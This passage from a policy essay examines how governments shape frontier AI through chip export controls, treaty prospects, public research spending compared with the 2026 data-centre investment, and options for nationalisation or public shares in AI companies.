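| May 2025 | Announces that it will drop the January rule | Looser |
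| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

Many of these changes responded to workarounds to earlier rules. The 2022 controls depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. The 2023 revision replaced that test with one based on a chip's performance relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

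The Biden administration's chip export rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit, the government would refuse almost all sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and every other country would get an allowance. The default allowance equalled the computing power of roughly 49,000 H100 chips. The government never enforced the rule.

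The December 2025 decision on the H200 followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. On 19 November 2026, a House committee chair released licensing records for the chips. They show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are now both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all the chips matched an H100, which is unlikely, they could simultaneously carry out more than 25 training runs of the size calculated above.

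None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent attributed the shortage of Chinese orders to China's effort to build its own chips. Washington could decide which chips Chinese companies were allowed to buy, but it could not make them buy any, and Beijing's policy seems to have mattered as much as the American licences.

### Renting chips from abroad

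The 2023 rule restricted chip exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly forbid a Chinese company from renting computing power in a country such as Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve such customers.

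The interim rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on that many chips, so the limit is strict for a frontier developer. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

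The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre can fall under the rule after its chips arrive, because the operator needs permission if it later begins using them to serve the restricted customers. Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check who their customers are. A treaty inspectorate would want these records too, but here they go to one government for use against its rivals.

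The legal basis is doubtful for much the same reason as in the Fable 5 case, because the Commerce Department had earlier advised that remote access was not controlled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had also supported a bill to extend its authority. Yet it now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rented computing. If a court disagrees, companies that followed the earlier advice will have a strong defence.

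Members of both parties want Congress to write some chip restrictions into law. Lau and colleagues describe efforts to add restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. A statute would be harder to reverse than a department's rule. That would help preserve the controls if they are wise, but it would also make it harder for a president to trade them for Chinese concessions.

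Export controls are good evidence that a government can shape AI development without building models. However, they are a poor substitute for a treaty, because they give Americans no right to inspect Chinese data centres and place no limit on American developers. If they lead China to make enough of its own chips, they may also make a later treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would then need access to factories that the United States and its allies have no influence over.

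### Would rivals ever agree?

Even if governments are the only actors able to make a treaty, they may never make one. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

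A simple model shows why belief in victory is such an obstacle. Let w be a government's estimate of its chance of winning the race, V the value of winning, r its estimate of the chance that racing ends in disaster, and L the loss from a disaster. If a treaty that both sides keep is worth T, the government prefers the treaty when

T > wV − rL

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty is worth 30 to each government (T), winning the race is worth 100 (V) and a disaster would mean a loss of 200 (L). If each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, racing seems worth 60 − 20 = 40, so both refuse the treaty. Each may believe its chance of winning is 60%, even though they cannot both be right. If a frightening accident raises their estimate of disaster to 20%, racing seems worth only 60 − 40 = 20, and both prefer the treaty. The model leaves out cheating,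 which would lower T for a government that did not trust the inspections.

On this account, rival governments can still agree to a treaty if both fear the same disaster and can check each other well enough. That is consistent with Chesterman's view that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that states can sometimes move quickly. He also cites climate change as a warning that scientific agreement may not be enough. Producers could develop substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but nothing similar can replace the military advantage that a government might expect from better AI.

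Recent arms control also gives reason to doubt that states will quickly agree on limits for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen that November to discuss nuclear risks, but El Balad's *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026) notes that their statement set no timetable for binding talks on reducing arsenals. The American and Russian governments let the limits lapse despite decades of experience in counting warheads, and they barely know how to verify limits on AI.

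Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, and some of that is possible now. Governments could pay for research on tamper-resistant monitoring, agree on what counts as an incident, and practise responding to one together. None of this requires trust or slower development. It would shorten the time between a crisis and a workable treaty. Inspections might eventually let states rely less on threats to sabotage each other's projects.

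The low chance of a treaty has mixed implications for Garfinkel's argument. It makes governments less likely to solve the problem, but it doesn't give anyone else the ability to solve it. If an uncontrolled race ends badly because two governments failed to agree, they will have mattered a great deal. Someone deciding whether to work on AI policy in a government also needs to estimate how much officials can raise the chance of agreement. The record since 2024 suggests that they can open a channel of communication or lose one when a president leaves office, but it includes no binding limit yet.

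## Public research money and public ownership

A government that cannot secure a treaty can still fund research at home. Under Garfinkel's fourth premise, private actors could not supply some remedies alone, including "absolutely enormous amounts of money" for research. In 2020 the obvious examples of spending on that scale were government projects, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon.

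### Manhattan, Apollo and the 2026 data centres

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That comes to about $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the totals today would be about $33 billion and $147 billion. Each project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year.

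Four technology companies plan to invest far more than that in 2026 alone. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the companies' latest forecasts, from late October, total $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

To express this as a share of the economy, one needs an estimate of US GDP in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects federal spending of $7,449 billion for the fiscal year, or 23.3% of GDP. Using the middle of the companies' range,

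GDP ≈ $7,449 billion ÷ 0.233 ≈ $32,000 billion

companies' share ≈ $730 billion ÷ $32,000 billion ≈ 2.3%

A government project that took 0.4% of GDP in 2026 would cost about $128 billion, so the four companies are spending nearly six times as much.

| | Total cost in today's dollars | Share of US GDP in the peak year | The same share of GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $33 billion over 5 years | 0.4% | About $128 billion |
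| Apollo | About $147 billion over 14 years | 0.4% | About $128 billion |
| Four companies in 2026 | $720–740 billion in one year | 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

Apollo received $3 billion in its peak year, 1966, or roughly $24 billion in today's dollars. The four companies invest that much every 12 days.

Other methods give a higher cost for the Moon landings. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the whole lunar effort, including the preparatory Gemini flights, at $326 billion in 2024 dollars. He uses NASA's cost index, which has risen faster than ordinary prices. He also calculates that the same share of the economy in 2020 would have been $717 billion. Even on that measure, the companies are spending about as much in one year as the country spent on the whole lunar programme.

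### What the money buys

The companies' figures cover data centres and equipment as well as research. They also include spending outside the United States and some that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. Alphabet said that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres, as Fitzgerald reports. A company can use the same server to train an experimental model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. The four companies do not publish how they divide server time between research and customer services.

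The comparison therefore depends on how much of the investment supports research. If the share is above about 18% ($128 billion ÷ $730 billion), private spending on AI research already exceeds the peak of either government project relative to the economy. The share seems to be much higher for OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimated spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It is presumably lower for the cloud companies, which also rent computers to banks and shops, but outsiders cannot tell how much lower.

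A fair comparison of public and private spending would include what companies spend on large machines, because these are part of the research effort in AI, as they were in the Manhattan Project. That project spent most of its money on plants that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

The 2020 premise no longer holds as a claim about who can pay to build capable AI systems, because the US government is not the only body that can. President Trump requested $181.4 billion for all federal research and development, civilian and military, in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Four companies are investing about four times that amount. The government could afford a comparable programme, which would take about a tenth of its annual spending.

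Private money could still run short. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the data centres now planned in the United States would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He projects that in 2026, for the first time, five large companies (the four above and Oracle) will invest more than their combined operating cash flow. The companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and debt, which can hide how much risk they have taken on. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% in a year.

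If lenders lost confidence in the AI industry, it might ask the government for help. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She quickly withdrew the remark, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A rescue would make public money decisive again and probably give the government more bargaining power than any research grant does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government briefly owned about 61% of General Motors.

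### Research that companies undersupply

Garfinkel listed research budgets among possible solutions to AI's risks, so he may not have been thinking of the cost of building AI systems. Companies can clearly afford research that makes AI safer, but they may not pay for enough of it, because some of it is partly a public good.

Suppose a safety technique costs 10 to develop and would save each of four developers 4 and everyone else 50. No developer would pay 10 to save 4. Together they would save 16, so they could profit by sharing the cost, although each would prefer to let the other three pay. If the technique saved each developer only 2, the four would save 8 in total. They would then not fund it even if they cooperated perfectly, and society would go without a technique worth 58.

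Companies have good reasons to fund much safety research, because customers will pay for the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Companies have weaker reasons to study failures that might appear only in future systems, or to publish findings that would save a rival money.

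Independent testing similarly has both private and public benefits. A developer gains from finding faults before its customers do, but it gains much less from tests whose bad results it cannot keep private, and those are the tests that benefit the public most. Once someone publishes a good test, every developer and regulator can use it at little extra cost.

Tools for verifying an international agreement have almost no private market. A chip that could prove what it had been used for would mainly interest governments that wanted to check on each other, and they won't need it until they have an agreement to verify. A chip maker that developed one now would bear the cost and might annoy its customers.

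Computer time for academic research is an ordinary private good, because two researchers cannot use the same chip at the same moment and a university can lock out people who do not pay. The results of that research are closer to a public good, since academics publish their findings and train students who later work elsewhere. Stanford HAI describes academia as falling further behind industry in funding, computing power and talent. If only employees of frontier developers can run large experiments, nobody else can repeat the experiments behind a developer's safety claims.

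### What governments spend

Governments fund all of this, but in modest amounts. Their largest AI programmes mostly aim to speed up science or industry and spend little on safety.

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | More than $320 million in awards announced in December 2025 | AI for scientific research |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years recommended in 2023; up to $35 million over five years offered for an operations centre in 2025 | Computing, data and models for researchers |
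| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024; $300 million over three years proposed in June 2026 | Testing and standards |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £66 million for 2025–26 | Testing and safety research |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | A €20 billion fund announced in February 2025 | Large data centres for European developers |

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for training AI on scientific problems, but it provided no new money. The awards the department announced a month later equal about four hours of the four companies' investment in 2026.

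The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers, mostly at universities, access to computers they could not afford. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a medium-sized AI campus of 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion, so the recommended budget would pay for about a third of one. The pilot has relied heavily on donations, including $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. Researchers who want to check the industry's claims may therefore depend on the industry for the computers they need to do it.

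If Congress passed the June 2026 proposal, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would receive $100 million a year, about ten times its predecessor's 2024 budget. That would still equal little more than an hour of the companies' investment. But a testing body can spend less than it costs to build a model, as long as it has enough staff and computing time to test each important model properly. The proposed budget could pay for several hundred specialists.

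The UK's institute also gives grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had £27 million by February 2026. Partners supplied some of the money, and OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. An earlier programme offered £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

The European Union plans up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The EU would pay up to 17% of the construction cost, host countries would contribute at least as much, and companies would pay the rest. At American prices, €20 billion would build a little over half of a one-gigawatt campus. That sum matters more in Europe because private investment is much lower there. The research firm TS Lombard, cited in Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026),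 puts AI investment at about 0.2% of GDP in the euro area and about 2% in the United States.

### What companies and foundations spend on safety

Nobody knows how much companies spend on AI safety, because they do not report it separately and people disagree about what it includes. For example, a team that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work, but it may also be making the model more acceptable to business customers.

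Estimates of company spending on AI safety depend heavily on what counts as safety. A hypothetical developer with 200 safety researchers who cost $1 million each would spend $200 million a year on them. If the researchers also used 5% of a $10 billion computing budget, the total would be $700 million. If the company then counted customer-facing filters and ordinary cybersecurity, it might claim several billion. A plausible estimate for the whole industry could therefore range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. Even the lower end would exceed what the US and British testing bodies receive.

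Companies do not always commit the resources they promise. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Foundations publish their grants, so their figures are more reliable. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), long the largest donor in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI pledged $25 billion in October 2025, to be split between medical research and "AI resilience", with no firm timetable. If a tenth of that goes to safety over ten years, the nonprofit will spend more on safety each year than Britain's institute currently receives. It would also have a financial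 interest in OpenAI, whose products create some of the risks.

Some researchers conclude that companies have to do most of the safety research. At a 2024 event recorded in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the resources of academia and government "a drop in the bucket" and said the private sector needed to do more safety research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

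Governments could make companies spend more on safety without using public money. A law could require each developer to spend a set proportion of its research budget on safety, though companies would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety research. A levy that paid for independent research would avoid that problem. A levy of 0.1% on what the four companies are investing in 2026 would raise about $730 million a year, more than seven times what the June draft proposed for CAISI.

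### Whether money would solve the problem

A larger budget helps only if researchers know what to do with it. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan and Apollo projects with US research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. The government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on that research over 35 years, more than Apollo cost, but people have generally considered it less successful. Manhattan and Apollo each had one clear goal, building a bomb and landing on the Moon, and the government was the customer. Energy researchers had to find secure, clean and cheap sources that private buyers would want.

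By that standard, a general programme to "make AI safe" looks more like the energy research, because researchers disagree about what would count as success and private developers would have to adopt the results. Tests for dangerous abilities and tools for verifying treaties are closer to Apollo. An engineer can say whether a monitoring device resists tampering, and a government would use it. Such tests and tools are good places for a large public programme to start.

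Researchers may also be scarcer than money. If a few thousand people can do useful work on these problems, a budget of $128 billion would mostly raise their pay. Training more takes years and requires the academic posts and computers that NAIRR was supposed to provide. A smaller budget sustained for ten years may therefore achieve more than a sudden, enormous one. Legislatures don't always keep such commitments. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it.

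### Early funding and later control

Some people argue that the public already has a claim on AI because it paid for the early research. The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the general case in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often take the largest risks on new technology, years before private investors become interested, and then let companies keep the rewards. Public money helped develop the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri, all of which Apple put into the iPhone.

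The history of AI supports her account. US defence agencies funded leading AI laboratories from the 1960s. Canadian public money helped sustain Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks, the method behind today's models, when most researchers in the field thought it was a dead end.

Mazzucato's critics reply that officials neither foresaw nor designed these products. Alberto Mingardi argued in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that funding one ingredient of a successful product does not make the government the entrepreneur behind it. Companies also contributed a lot to the decisive steps in recent AI. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most language models use, in 2017.

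Even if Mazzucato is right about the history, early funding does not give a government control later. Researchers published most of the basic ideas, so anyone could use them. This openness leads markets to undersupply basic research, so governments pay for it, but it also means those governments cannot take the results back.

The US government gave up much of its control over patented inventions it funded in advance, through the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal money. An agency can require the owner to license an invention to others in certain circumstances, but no agency used that power in the four decades after the act passed. The government had more control over the internet's naming system because it held a contract for running the system, in addition to having funded the research.

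Mazzucato's practical advice avoids this objection because she wants governments to set terms when they provide the money. Her best example is two loans that the Department of Energy backed at about the same time. The solar company Solyndra received a $535 million loan guarantee and went bankrupt in 2011, leaving taxpayers with the loss. The car maker Tesla borrowed $465 million, repaid it early and became very valuable, but the government received only repayment with interest. The department had negotiated a right to Tesla shares if the company failed to repay, but Mazzucato thought it should have asked for shares if Tesla succeeded.

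Governments can apply this lesson to new support, such as contracts, cheap loans and public land for data centres, but it gives them little influence over companies that no longer need their help.

### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned roughly as follows:

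1. AI will soon become powerful enough to decide wars.
2. Start-ups cannot protect such systems from Chinese spies, and nobody should trust a chief executive with military power of that kind.
3. As the systems improve, officials will recognise this and intervene.
4. They will bring the leading laboratories together in a national project, probably through contracts like those the Pentagon has with aircraft makers.

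In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, so the idea had some official support.

The deadline has not passed, but events so far only partly fit the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected investment in AI to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably reach that figure. Aschenbrenner was also right that officials would come to treat frontier models as a security matter. But officials have not merged the laboratories, and because private investors are paying for the data centres, a government project would need a justification other than funding.

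*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the government would gain control gradually without taking ownership. Officials would combine tools such as security requirements, export controls, defence contracts and oversight of company decisions, and tighten them as the danger grew. The events of 2026 fit this forecast better. The government took a model off the market by letter, arranged to see new models before release, and set deadlines for companies to hire auditors.

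"Nationalisation" may be too strong a word for what has happened. Regulators also inspect banks and tell them how much capital to hold, and few people call the banks nationalised. AI companies still choose what to build and keep the profits. The term would be more accurate if officials began to decide which models a company trained, or could remove its executives.

### One project or several

A single national project could take over the leading companies' work even if they remained private on paper. Its supporters make a strong argument about security. If five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model's weights to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. One well-guarded project with a 25% chance would be safer. But every hostile intelligence service would then concentrate on the same target, and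 if its risk rose above 41%, the merger would have made theft more likely. (These numbers are invented too.)

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western efforts would do more harm than good. A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might give it time to be careful, but it could also alarm China into racing harder. They were unsure whether a single project would be more secure, partly because a government can help several companies protect themselves. Their deciding concern was that a single project would concentrate power, whereas several projects can check one another and customers can leave a developer that abuses its position.

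Events in 2026 support the point about checks. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and independent organisations investigated OpenAI's agents. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice a secret project's mistakes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions about the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave it unlimited funding without knowing what it was doing. The project's cost rose to about 15 times the original estimate. Such secrecy may be tolerable in a world war, but in peacetime it would help anyone planning the kind of AI-assisted coup that Forethought warns about.

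Supporters of public ownership can reply that private companies are also secretive and that the public doesn't elect their leaders. A public project could have an inspector general, judges with security clearance and a congressional committee with full access. Such a project would be better than one dominant company with no supervision, but it is less clearly better than several companies that all face inspection.

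Weak state capacity is another objection to public ownership, since a ministry that struggles to hire people to test a model would struggle even more to build one. The United States has long used contractors to run government laboratories, which is a partial solution. The government owns the Los Alamos laboratory, but the University of California ran it for more than 60 years, and contractors still run it. A publicly owned AI project could likewise keep the companies' staff and managers. The government would still need enough expertise to judge their advice, and it could no longer compare one company's claims with a competitor's.

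### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also own part of a company, and its control then depends far more on the terms of its stake than on the size. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, paying $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already awarded. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. That share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. In China, a state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

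Proposals made in 2026 would extend public ownership to AI companies, either through government stakes or through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no stocks, a share in the growth that AI produces. OpenAI left open how to raise the initial money.

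Such a fund would pay little at first. Before SpaceX went public in 2026, Forbes Croatia reported that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Anthropic and OpenAI might each be valued at close to $1 trillion when they listed their shares. A 10% stake in all three would then be worth about $300 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, 340 million Americans would each get about $35 a year. The case for a fund depends on the possibility that AI will do much of the work people now do. Company profits might then be many times larger while wages fell, and the fund would act as a kind of insurance against lost wages.

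The government already taxes those profits at 21%. A tax covers every profitable company, so officials don't have to guess which AI developer will win. Shares have some advantages over a tax. They can rise in value before a company makes a profit, and a company cannot reduce their value by moving its income abroad. But a future government could sell the shares or spend the fund, much as it could cut the tax.

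More seriously, a government that owns shares in a company profits from the products it is supposed to regulate. If the US government had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, suspending Fable 5 would have cost the Treasury money. If it had owned a tenth of a competitor, people would have suspected its motives even more than they did. The government's share of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China created a similar conflict, because officials had restricted those sales on security grounds.

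The US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. Critics said that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split its work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government could likewise separate a public fund that holds AI shares from the officials who test models and investigate accidents. The fund's managers would then have no say over safety, so the public would receive dividends without the control that some supporters of public ownership want.
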